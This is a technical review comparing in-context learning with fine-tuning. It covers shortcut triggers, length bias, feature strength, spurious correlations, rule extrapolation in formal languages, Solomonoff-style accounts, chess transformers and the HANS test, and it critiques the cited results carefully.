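Researchers can see more clearly what a model picks up from its prompt when they use a feature with no prior connection to the label. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added such a feature as a trigger, either a common word or a neutral sentence ("This is a shortcut."), to every example with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, so a model that follows the trigger gets these texts wrong.

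All six models, from the GPT-2 and OPT families, lost accuracy. On one set of film reviews, GPT-2 Large fell from 63.46% to 22.01% when the trigger was a word, far below chance. The trigger could not have indicated sentiment before the model read the prompt. Adding it only to the examples or only to the test texts changed accuracy little, so the drop did not happen simply because the trigger made the texts harder to understand.

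Tang and colleagues also report that larger models relied more on the triggers. Their results for the OPT models support this only in part. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, on two of their datasets:

| OPT model | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 5.75 | 21.83 | 49.76 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.82 | 27.36 | 58.56 |
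| 6.7 billion | 8.51 | 23.61 | 49.19 |
| 13 billion | 20.63 | 33.72 | 34.58 |

The largest model lost the most on film reviews but the least on product reviews with the sentence trigger. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is also weak because the smaller one scored about 50% on the original reviews, so it had not learned the task from the prompt.

In prompts with eight examples, a trigger hurt performance more when it appeared in just one example than when it appeared in all four examples of its label. A learner that weighed evidence by counting examples should show the opposite pattern. Performance dropped most when the trigger came at the end.

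Text length is a more natural shortcut. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, took the shortest examples of one class and the longest of the other. They put 16 of these examples in the prompts of five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned the models on 200 of them. In both cases, the models were less accurate on test texts whose length didn't match the examples of their class. In prompts, the effect generally appeared with about eight examples and usually grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce the effect.

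Schoch and Ji found no consistent effect of model size in OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, which is another reason to doubt that larger models generally take more shortcuts. They also found that they could counteract a fine-tuned model's length bias by giving it prompt examples that paired the labels with the opposite lengths.

In the GPT-3 experiments, both models chose sentiment over length more than 98% of the time, but on sentence pairs davinci followed length about half the time. Length may have had more effect in Schoch and Ji's experiments than in the sentiment test because they used examples from the extremes of length and mostly harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. A shortcut probably has more influence when the intended feature is hard for the model to use, which would make the choice depend on both pretraining and the examples.

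### A strength for each feature

A fine-tuned classifier's training examples can also fit two rules equally well. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to put Spanish code in one category and English prose in the other. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language. They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs of features drawn from a set of 37, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical subject matter and whether the passage made false claims.

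The results were regular enough to give each feature a single score, its feature strength. Let $\Delta(A,B)$ be the logarithm of the odds that the classifier follows feature $A$ rather than $B$, averaged over the two combinations left out of training. Then

$$\Delta(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two strengths. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. With natural logarithms, a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time.

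Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits throughout a text, were among the strongest features. Lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest, which is a problem for training classifiers to detect them. The rankings were similar in four other models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. This similarity across models from different developers suggests that the preferences come from pretraining, although it may also arise from using the same set of passages for every model.

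A single score per feature doesn't fully predict which feature a classifier will learn. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood. When the researchers reversed the pairing, so that confident passages were sad and hesitant ones happy, it learned confidence. The features themselves hadn't changed, so the pairing must have affected which one it learned. When two features were about equally strong, training again on the same data sometimes produced a classifier that had learned the other feature, and about 40% of the training runs produced one that gave nearly every passage the same label.

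The researchers also added a third combination of features, labelled by the weaker feature, which turns the cue conflict into a partial exposure test. The classifier labelled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed once the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, which corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Without the cue-conflict results, these failures could have looked like exemplar-based generalisation.

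Evidence is limited on whether in-context learning has the same preferences as fine-tuning. When the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead, the resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.63 with the one from fine-tuning. However, this comparison used only 32 pairs, and the model could barely classify from its prompt. The project was also informal, an AI system did much of the work, and the lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

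### Training a learner to resist one feature

If the preference comes from training, different training should change it. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers to classify pictures of land birds and water birds from up to 512 labelled examples in the context. Most water birds appeared against water and most land birds against land, but 10% of each kind had the opposite background. A rule based on the bird therefore fit the examples slightly better than one based on the background.

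Ordinary training failed in two ways. The same pictures always had the same labels, so the transformer could store the task in its weights. It ignored its context and did no better with 512 examples than with two. It also relied on the background. To fix the first problem, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the numbers that represented each picture, using a new order for every training sequence. The model then had to work out from the examples what the numbers meant. To fix the second, they kept the link between bird and background in the context but removed it from the pictures that the model had to label, so relying on the background no longer reduced its training errors.

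Each method's score was its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified least accurately. The resulting learner beat ordinary training on the same examples at almost all context lengths. It also beat GroupDRO, a method designed to minimise the error on the worst group.

But the model had mostly learned to ignore this particular background. When Harutyunyan and colleagues changed the task to classifying the background, accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group. When they added a strong artificial background signal to the pictures, the model classified every picture with the usual pairing correctly and every picture with the opposite pairing incorrectly. Training had replaced one fixed preference with another, which did not extend to a signal in a different form.

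Training on many tasks made the learner more general. Harutyunyan and colleagues built these tasks from pairs of animal and plant categories, copying some features of one category into a minority of the other's examples. The new model showed almost no sign of relying on the copied features, even for categories it hadn't seen, and it did well on the original bird pictures. When the artificial background signal was added, the model worked until the signal reached about 40% of the average size of a picture's representation. The method requires someone to identify the unwanted feature when building the training tasks.

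### Does the demonstrated rule apply at all?

The GPT-3, grammar and planted-trigger experiments used models released by 2023, so their scores are out of date. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on a related conflict, between a rule that fits the examples and a fact the model should already know. The benchmark has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories. In one question, a user presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, followed by three worked examples. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

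Li and colleagues counted only answers that matched one of the two rules and calculated the share that matched reality. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%, Kimi K3 44.78% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.56%. The other three models scored between 37% and 43%.

These numbers don't show which rule the same models would follow if two rules fit the examples equally well, because the true rule doesn't fit the examples here. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be based on reasonable readings of the question. The user in the force example defines "motion force" as the actual average net force, so a model could take the question to be about the user's theory.

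The examples seem to have caused most of the effect. In the Qwen3 base models, removing them raised the share of realistic answers by 29.83 points on average, whereas removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.53. Larger models were better at finding a rule in the prompt but no better at deciding whether to use it. From the 0.6-billion- to the 14-billion-parameter version, scores on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the share of realistic answers fell slightly, from 27.58% to 24.12%.

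Li and colleagues then trained models to make that decision, using a method called Jurisdiction In-Context Learning, or J-ICL. In some training prompts, the demonstrated rule applied to the question. In others, the wording indicated that the rule was private, hypothetical or not in use, and the correct answer followed the real rule instead. The models received no explicit label for the type of prompt and learned only from the final answers.

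| Model | Before training | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.50% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

Symbol tuning, an earlier method, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary ones so a model has to learn from the examples. It made the two larger Qwen models much more likely to follow the false rules. J-ICL improved three of the four models and raised their scores on ordinary in-context learning, but all four still followed the false rule more often than the true one.

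The trained models could have learned a shortcut, such as rejecting any rule described as private. Li and colleagues checked this with prompts that called the same rule either private or official but stated in both cases that it applied. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, so it probably wasn't just reacting to the word "private" when the prompt stated clearly that the rule applied. The test doesn't cover prompts where the model has to infer from the wording whether the rule applies, as it does in the benchmark.

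## What happens when an input breaks one rule but can still obey another?

Rule extrapolation means continuing to obey one rule after the prompt has broken another. Mészáros and colleagues tested it on small networks that write strings one symbol at a time. The networks started from random weights and their prompts contained no examples, so they could learn the rules only through training.

In the a-and-b language, R1 requires equal numbers of a's and b's, and R2 requires all the a's to come first. The training set contained all 128 strings of up to 256 symbols that obey both rules, such as "aabb" and "aaabbb".

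The opening "bbaab" has already broken R2, but one more a would satisfy R1. Mészáros and colleagues score R1 on the whole string, including the opening. Since the whole string can't satisfy R2, they score that rule on the added symbols only. These are some possible completions of "bbaab":

| Added symbols | Total a's and b's | R1 | R2 (added symbols only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 and 3 | broken | obeyed |
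| a | 3 and 3 | obeyed | obeyed |
| aab | 4 and 4 | obeyed | obeyed |
| baa | 4 and 4 | obeyed | broken |
| b | 2 and 4 | broken | obeyed |

The scores cover only completions that the network ended by producing an end-of-string symbol. At each step, the network output the symbol it assigned the highest probability.

### Six languages

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the test with five other languages, each defined by two rules. They compared several architectures, including the transformer and the LSTM, an older recurrent network that keeps a running memory. The table shows how often each architecture obeyed R1 after the opening had broken R2, with the standard deviation across training runs. Chance is the score of a model that assigns equal probability to every possible next symbol, including the end of the string.

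| Language | R1 (can still be obeyed) | R2 (already broken) | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b first, with an even number of a's | even number of a's | starts with b | 44.5% ± 46.1 | 86.2% ± 14.3 | 50.0% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | b's before a's | 6.7% ± 21.4 | 100% ± 0 | 50.0% |
| a's, then as many b's | equal numbers | a's before b's | 65.7% ± 16.2 | 37.6% ± 20.9 | 15.4% |
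| nested brackets | square brackets paired and nested | round brackets paired and nested | 98.0% ± 9.0 | 54.3% ± 28.2 | 12.7% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | equal numbers | a's before b's before c's | 18.7% ± 8.5 | 6.8% ± 3.6 | 0.3% |
| paired brackets, nested or not | square brackets paired | round brackets paired | 98.0% ± 4.5 | 100% ± 0 | 12.7% |

No architecture was best on every language. The transformer did better than the LSTM on three languages and about equally well on the last, but it failed on the first two, which require tracking whether the number of a's is odd or even (its parity). An LSTM can do this by flipping one bit of memory at every a. A transformer has no such running memory, and Mészáros and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers struggle with parity. Making the transformer larger did not meaningfully help.

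The transformer also failed in these two languages on openings that obeyed both rules, satisfying R1 only 39.3% of the time in the first language and 15.8% in the second. It had not reliably learned R1, so the test could not show whether it would extrapolate the rule. Parity may not fully explain this, because in the second language the transformer also obeyed the simple order rule on only 18.2% of ordinary openings. Its test loss, which measures how well it predicts the next symbol in new strings from the language, was almost the same as the LSTM's in both languages.

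The bracket results are at the other extreme, but the test was easier. Every broken opening began with a stray closing round bracket and an opening square bracket, followed by symbols that were already paired. Adding one closing square bracket was therefore always enough to satisfy R1, so a network could get a perfect score without counting. Copying the ending that worked in training would not have earned a perfect score, though, because ordinary openings began with "([" and needed both a square and a round bracket to close them. After a broken opening, that ending would have left a second stray round bracket, which counted as an error under R2. The transformer scored 100% on R2 with nested brackets, so it had adjusted its ending to the broken opening.

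### What simpler habits would score

For the a-and-b language, the transformer scored 66%. Chance is 15%, but random writing is a weak baseline because a model can score higher by always stopping immediately. The test used all 256 strings of eight a's and b's as openings. Five of these can still become strings of the language, which leaves 251 broken ones. Sixty-nine of the broken openings already have four of each letter, so stopping immediately scores 69/251, or 27.5%. A simple linear model did this and got exactly that score. Mamba, a newer architecture without attention, scored only slightly higher, at 29.6%.

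Another 89 of the broken openings have too many a's, and 93 have too many b's. In training, the networks only had to add b's until they matched the a's. A network that does the same here, and stops at once if there are already enough b's, will balance every opening with too many a's and none with too many b's.

| Habit | Share of the 251 broken openings that end up balanced |
|---|---|
| write at random | 15.4% |
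| stop immediately | 27.5% |
| add b's until they match the a's, otherwise stop | 62.9% |
| add whichever letter there is less of | 100% |

The last two habits produce the same strings in training, so telling them apart requires openings with too many b's, such as "bbaab". To balance one of these, a network has to write an a after a b, which never happens in the training data. A single score for all the broken openings doesn't show how often the networks did this. The transformer's average was slightly above 62.9%, so if every run completed all its strings, at least one training run must have balanced some of these openings. But most of the average could come from continuing to add b's as usual. Scoring the two kinds of unbalanced opening separately would show whether it does.

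An earlier experiment suggests the same caution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a slightly smaller transformer on the same language 20 times. It obeyed R1 on 43.7% of broken openings on average, with individual runs ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%. The best run scored the same as a model that only adds b's would.

The three-letter language has a different baseline. Its openings were five symbols long, and five symbols can't contain equal numbers of three letters, so stopping immediately always fails. But always adding one c and stopping would balance about 12% of the broken openings, namely those with two a's, two b's and one c. The LSTM and Mamba scored below that, at 6.8% and 9.9%. The transformer's 18.7% was higher, though it still failed on most openings. (The published chance level of 0.3% may be a misprint. Applying the same definition to all the broken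 openings gives about 3.3%.)

### How firm are the numbers?

Mészáros and colleagues report the highest rule accuracies, rather than the accuracy at a training step fixed in advance, because small differences in test loss can go with large differences in accuracy. Their averages show what each architecture can reach and are probably higher than a user would get by stopping training at an arbitrary point. This choice may explain part of the gap between their 65.7% and the 43.7% of Reizinger and colleagues.

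Most of the results are averages over five runs that differed in their random starting weights, and the runs varied widely. In the first parity language, the transformer's mean was 44.5%, and its standard deviation was even larger. On a scale from 0 to 100%, such a spread means that some runs did very well and others almost completely failed, so the mean doesn't describe a typical run.

The ranking also depends on how the networks generate their output. When they drew each symbol at random according to its predicted probability, instead of always taking the most likely one, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. So the transformer's advantage on the a-and-b language depends partly on always taking the most likely symbol.

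For comparison, 14 people filled in an online questionnaire in which they saw three complete strings from a language and then finished several broken openings "as you see fit". They obeyed R1 in 65.4% of answers for the first parity language and 41.5% for the a-and-b language. The transformer scored higher on the a-and-b language, but Mészáros and colleagues stress that the comparison is rough. The people had three examples instead of 128, and their openings were shorter. They could also look back at the examples while answering, as a model can when it learns in context. The networks had only their weights.

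### Why more data cannot settle the answer

Training on more strings from the language would not tell a network how to complete "bbaab". Let $p(x)$ be the probability of string $x$ in the language and $q(x)$ the probability that the network gives it. With unlimited data, training minimises

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

Every string that begins with "bbaab" has $p(x) = 0$, so it contributes nothing to the loss. After this opening, one network could add an a, another could stop, and a third could write a hundred b's. They would all have the same loss if they made the same predictions after every opening that has nonzero probability. Reizinger and colleagues call the completion non-identifiable, meaning that the data distribution doesn't determine it.

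They showed this by training two more versions of their transformer on the ordinary strings and additional broken openings. The completions of these openings always balanced the letters for one version and never did for the other.

| Training | Loss on new strings from the language | R1 obeyed after a broken opening |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| plus unbalanced completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
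| plus balanced completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The loss was nearly the same in all three cases, but the behaviour on broken openings was very different. The additional examples, which came from outside the language, influenced that behaviour. The network trained only on ordinary strings had no such examples, so its 43.7% must come from its inductive bias. A network uses the same weights for all openings, so what it learns from ordinary strings also affects its answers to broken ones.

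Few prompts to a large language model have a probability of exactly zero, since almost any text could appear somewhere in its training data. Reizinger and colleagues show that very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose that broken openings make up one millionth of the data, and that one model gives their correct completions 100 times less probability than another. The two models' losses would differ by about $10^{-6} \times \ln 100$, or 0.000005, which is far less than the run-to-run variation of about 0.001 among identically trained networks in their experiment.

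### An ideal learner that prefers short explanations

If the data don't determine how to complete a broken opening, an ideal learner needs another basis for choosing. Mészáros and colleagues propose one based on Solomonoff induction, a 1960s theory of prediction in which a learner considers every explanation that can be written as a computer program and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

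In their version, an explanation $p_i$ specifies how to continue every possible opening, including those that never occur. After seeing the training data $D$, the learner predicts the next symbol $x$ by averaging over all the explanations:

$$P(x \mid \text{opening}, D) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(x \mid \text{opening}), \qquad w_i \propto 2^{-K_i} \, p_i(D).$$

Here $p_i(D)$ measures how well the explanation fits the training data, and $K_i$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit therefore halves the explanation's weight.

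For instance, one explanation might be "add whichever letter there is less of". Another might be the same except that it adds seven a's after any opening that begins with "bb". Both fit the training strings equally well, but the second needs an extra clause. If the clause takes 20 bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so it has almost no effect on the learner's predictions.

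However, the preference for short programs may not always favour rule extrapolation. The rule "add b's until they match the a's, otherwise stop" also fits all the training strings, and its program may be just as short. If that program were three bits shorter, the rule would have eight times the weight, and the ideal learner would usually stop after "bbaab". The exact lengths depend on the programming language. Mészáros and colleagues argue only informally that their account agrees with rule extrapolation, and they don't calculate what it predicts for particular openings.

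The equation updates the weights on the training data but not on the opening. A correct model of the language gives "bbaab" a probability of zero, so counting the opening as evidence would eliminate every explanation that strictly forbids it, including the correct one. Standard Solomonoff induction can't make this separation because it would treat the training data and the test as a single sequence. The drawback of the modified version is that the initial weights still affect the completion of a broken opening after any amount of training. Standard Solomonoff predictions converge on the true probabilities whatever the initial weights, as long as every explanation starts with some weight.

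No computer can carry out this calculation. It requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every explanation, which is the length of the shortest program for it. No general procedure can find that length, partly because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish running. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Mészáros and colleagues therefore offer the account as a standard for judging practical methods. Researchers can use approximations instead. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) gives the example of minimum description length, which others have applied to neural networks.

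Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a related account that can be calculated because it includes only two explanations, the memorising and generalising solutions described earlier. Its predictions are an average of the two, weighted by how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. With three adjustable parameters, this average almost perfectly matched the predictions of small transformers throughout training, on three kinds of task, which supports the general idea of a trade-off between fit and simplicity. But the tests used new tasks of a familiar kind, not openings that break a rule, and the researchers chose the two explanations in advance.

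### The simpler rule comes first

Mészáros and colleagues also looked for a preference for simplicity during training. They tracked the probabilities a transformer gave to all 256 complete strings of eight a's and b's. At the start, the probabilities were roughly even. After 600 passes through the training data, the transformer gave higher probabilities to strings with all the a's before the b's, whether or not there were equal numbers of each. By about 9,700 passes, nearly all the probability was on strings that obeyed both rules.

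R2 is simpler in one sense, since obeying it only requires a model to remember whether it has written a b yet, while R1 requires counting. The normative account would predict that a model learns R2 first if the program for R2 alone is much shorter than the one for both rules. Mészáros and colleagues argue that it is, but they can't measure the lengths.

The order in which a model learns the rules is weaker evidence about how it handles an opening that breaks one of them, because this analysis used complete strings. A model that learns the simple rule first could still stop following both once an opening breaks one. The LSTM also favoured R2 before learning both rules, but only briefly, and it extrapolated R1 less well than the transformer. Mamba gave the most probability to ordered strings even before training began. The published curves show one training run for each architecture.

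### Legal moves on unfamiliar chessboards

Three of the same researchers later tried the idea on a larger scale in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about half a billion chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. This model also learned from scratch, received only the current position, and nothing forced its moves to be legal.

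The training data excluded every chess position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise legally when a player moves a pawn to the far end of the board and exchanges it for another piece. The tests also included shuffled starting positions, as in the variant Chess960, and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

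| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 knights, 2 to 4 rooks and the kings | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model mostly followed the rules even where it no longer found good moves. Measuring skill by agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the loss of skill on shuffled starting positions, because many opening moves are about equally good. In Chess960, 88.8% of the model's first moves were among Stockfish's ten best, compared with 13.8% on the boards full of knights.

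An extra queen breaks a pattern in the training positions but doesn't change how any piece moves. A model that has learned each piece's moves separately can apply them without accounting for the extra queen. Any legal move also counts as a success, and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. After "bbaab" in the broken-string test, by contrast, the model has to count the letters in the part of the string that is already wrong.

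In chess, a player may not move a piece if this would expose their own king to attack, a rule that depends on several pieces at once. In a set of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar positions, the model made four illegal moves, all of which broke this rule. It made only four such errors in 342 positions where the rule restricted a piece.

### The same conjunction in a prompt and in the weights

None of these experiments compares fine-tuning with in-context learning, and all the networks learned from scratch. Apparently, nobody had published a test by October 2026 that taught a pretrained language model the same conjunction through its prompt and through fine-tuning, and then gave it an opening that breaks one rule. The closest work, by Ghosh and colleagues, compared the two methods on formal languages but changed the grammar instead of breaking one rule of a conjunction.

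The normative account suggests why fine-tuned and in-context learners might differ. A fine-tuned model stores the examples in its weights and receives the opening that breaks R2 separately, much as in the modified equation. In a prompt, the examples and the opening form one sequence, as in standard Solomonoff induction. The opening can then count as evidence that strings don't always obey R2, and perhaps that R1 is unreliable too. We don't know whether a real model would respond this way.

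For this test, the experimenter should use unfamiliar symbols, because pretrained models have probably seen strings like "aaabbb" in textbooks. Results on openings that break a rule are informative only if both versions of the model reliably obey both rules on ordinary openings. The experimenter should also report results separately for openings with too many of the second symbol, because these distinguish a model that balances the two symbols from one that only continues the pattern it has seen.

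## Does fine-tuning or context hold up better when the rule changes or a familiar cue fails?

Outside the training examples, a familiar cue may no longer predict the right answer, or the rule itself may change, so that even a model that learned the old rule perfectly makes mistakes. Researchers have compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on both problems, and on whether models can work out the consequences of new facts. Fine-tuning did better in some comparisons and in-context learning in others, and on changed rules the two were about equal.

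### Changing the rules of a grammar

Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on changed rules, using 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Strings in their main artificial language are about 50 digits long. A grammar builds each string from the top down, with two equally likely options at every step. At the lowest level, one kind of unit becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", another becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7". Each string contains five or eight units of each kind, and their order depends on the higher-level rules.

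Ghosh and colleagues used the same strings for fine-tuning and in-context learning, without instructions. They fine-tuned the models for 50 passes over the strings and used the result from the best pass. For in-context learning, they listed the strings in the prompt and tried repeating the list up to 16 times, but repetition made the results worse.

The probability that a model gives to valid strings isn't a fair basis for comparing the modes, because the prompted model has a list of examples in its input and the fine-tuned model doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested whether a model, within one mode, finds valid strings more probable than invalid ones. They made the hardest invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single symbol in a valid string. The score is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $\ell(s)$ is the model's loss on string $s$,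 which is lower for more probable strings, then

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\ell(\text{valid}) < \ell(\text{invalid})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(\ell(\text{valid}) = \ell(\text{invalid})\big)$$

for a valid and an invalid string drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three valid strings have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three invalid ones have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, then eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Raising all six losses by the same amount would change nothing, which is why the score is comparable across modes. A high AUC doesn't mean that the model would write only valid strings if left to generate its own.

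On the original language, every model reached an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning was much more variable. With up to 32 examples, the Qwen models averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models 0.59. Given the same number of examples, most models did better with fine-tuning, although in-context learning came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two worst in-context learners, even though its close relative Llama3-8B classified pairs of numbers about equally well in both modes. Similar performance in both modes on one task therefore doesn't guarantee the same on another.

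In-context learning also depended more than fine-tuning on which symbols the language used. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that models barely see in pretraining, Qwen-2.5-7B learned the grammar much less well from its prompt, while fine-tuning was less affected. Experimenters often choose unfamiliar symbols to exclude prior knowledge, but this result suggests that doing so can put a prompted model at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the rule.

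For the out-of-distribution test, models learned the original language and then had to separate valid from invalid strings in five related ones. The first related language changed one grammar rule, and each later one kept the previous changes and added another. The first change introduced "1 3 2", presumably in place of "1 2 3", and the second introduced "5 6". As published, the fourth and fifth replacement rules are already in the original grammar, which may be a misprint. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally well, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

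A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly and kept to it would show a similar decline. After the first change, a string has five or eight places where "1 3 2" can appear, each with a probability of one half. The sequence appears about three times per string on average, and only 1.8% of strings don't contain it. Nearly all the valid test strings therefore violate the old grammar, and the invalid ones violate it only slightly more.

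Suppose a model ranks strings by how many times they break the old grammar, where each changed unit counts as one break and each random edit adds one more. Its AUC would be 1 on the original language, about 0.68 after one change and 0.59 after three. Real models use more information than this, and may, for instance, adapt to "1 3 2" after its first appearance in a string. But the calculation shows that scores can fall without a weakness in either mode. The training strings gave no hint of which rules would change, so no learner could have prepared for the test.

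The tie therefore shows that both modes depended about equally on the language they had learned. It doesn't show that they would give the same answers to inputs on which several rules are still possible. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two modes' losses on identical test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Two learners with the same AUC can therefore have high losses on different strings.

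Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend in-context learning when the test language differs from the training language, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the model keeps its general command of language. Fine-tuning specialises the model in the training language and brings no advantage on others. The argument is sensible in practice, but the grammar experiments did not measure how much general command of language the fine-tuned models had lost.

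### When shared words stop being a clue

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In the usual datasets, the first sentence often implies the second when they share most of their words, so a model can do quite well by matching words. HANS, a test set from 2019, includes pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the first implies the second in only half of them. "The judge and the pilot laughed" implies "The judge laughed", but "The judge thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the judge". A model that answers yes whenever the words match scores 50% on these pairs, the same as guessing.

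Fine-tuned models had a reputation for failing this test, while GPT-3 scored 75.3% on it from a prompt. But GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned models, which had also learned from complete datasets instead of a few examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at equal model size. It used seven OPT models, all pretrained on the same data, and gave each method 16 examples from one of two ordinary inference datasets, RTE or MNLI, repeating this with ten sets of examples.

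Because accuracy can change a good deal during fine-tuning, Mosbach and colleagues reported results both for the checkpoint that did best on ordinary sentence pairs and for the one that did best on HANS. The table shows fine-tuning's average lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, when both used the same model.

| Parameters | RTE examples, chosen on RTE | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
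|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

Comparing models of different sizes can reverse the result and make in-context learning look more robust than fine-tuning. With RTE examples and checkpoints chosen on RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model was 11 points ahead of the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one.

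Fine-tuning's large leads in the middle of the table also need care, because they are over models that could barely do the test from a prompt. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Taken with these scores, the differences between models imply that the prompted 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about 50% in both cases, and the 13-billion-parameter one only two or three points more. At 30 billion parameters, where prompting had begun to work, fine-tuning was ahead only when Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its score on HANS.

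Selecting models by their accuracy on HANS requires labelled examples of the failure the test is meant to reveal. Mosbach and colleagues showed that a few examples are enough, since accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. But a developer who had those 50 examples could also train on them or put some in the prompt. A fair comparison would let both fine-tuning and in-context learning use them.

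The choice of checkpoint mattered because, in some fine-tuning runs, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after about 75 training steps, which suggests that the model had switched to a different way of solving the task. Accuracy also varied widely between runs that differed only in their 16 examples. In-context learning was unstable too, because it depended heavily on the wording around the examples.

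Increasing the fine-tuning data to 128 examples improved the larger models' performance on HANS, while the smallest improved on ordinary pairs but still did poorly on HANS. Prompts could not hold that many examples, because even 32 RTE examples exceeded the 2,048 tokens that OPT can read at once. Fine-tuning also matched or beat in-context learning in all five sizes of Pythia, another model family, with leads of up to eight points.

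These experiments show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce models that fail on HANS. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning is more robust than in-context learning, because the prompted models were so limited. Current models are much better at learning from prompts and can read far more examples, so the size of the gaps in 2023 is a poor guide to how they would perform.

In a newer test on MNLI, Ghosh and colleagues also had models learn from sentence pairs in one genre and classify pairs from another. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning both within and across genres, whereas the two tied on the changed grammars. They attribute the discrepancy to natural-language datasets having no clear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text. Some models may also have seen MNLI in pretraining. A simpler difference between the tests is that a change of genre leaves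 the meaning of "implies" the same, so whatever a model has correctly learned about it remains useful, whereas a changed grammar rule makes part of what the model learned wrong.

### Drawing conclusions from new facts

In-context learning did better than fine-tuning in experiments that tested whether a model could infer what follows from facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information, either by fine-tuning it on documents or by placing the documents in its prompt. One dataset had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test reversed these comparisons, so the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.

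Another dataset had 69 syllogisms, which are pairs of statements that together imply a third. For example, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The invented words prevented the model from relying on prior knowledge, and it did no better than chance without the training data.

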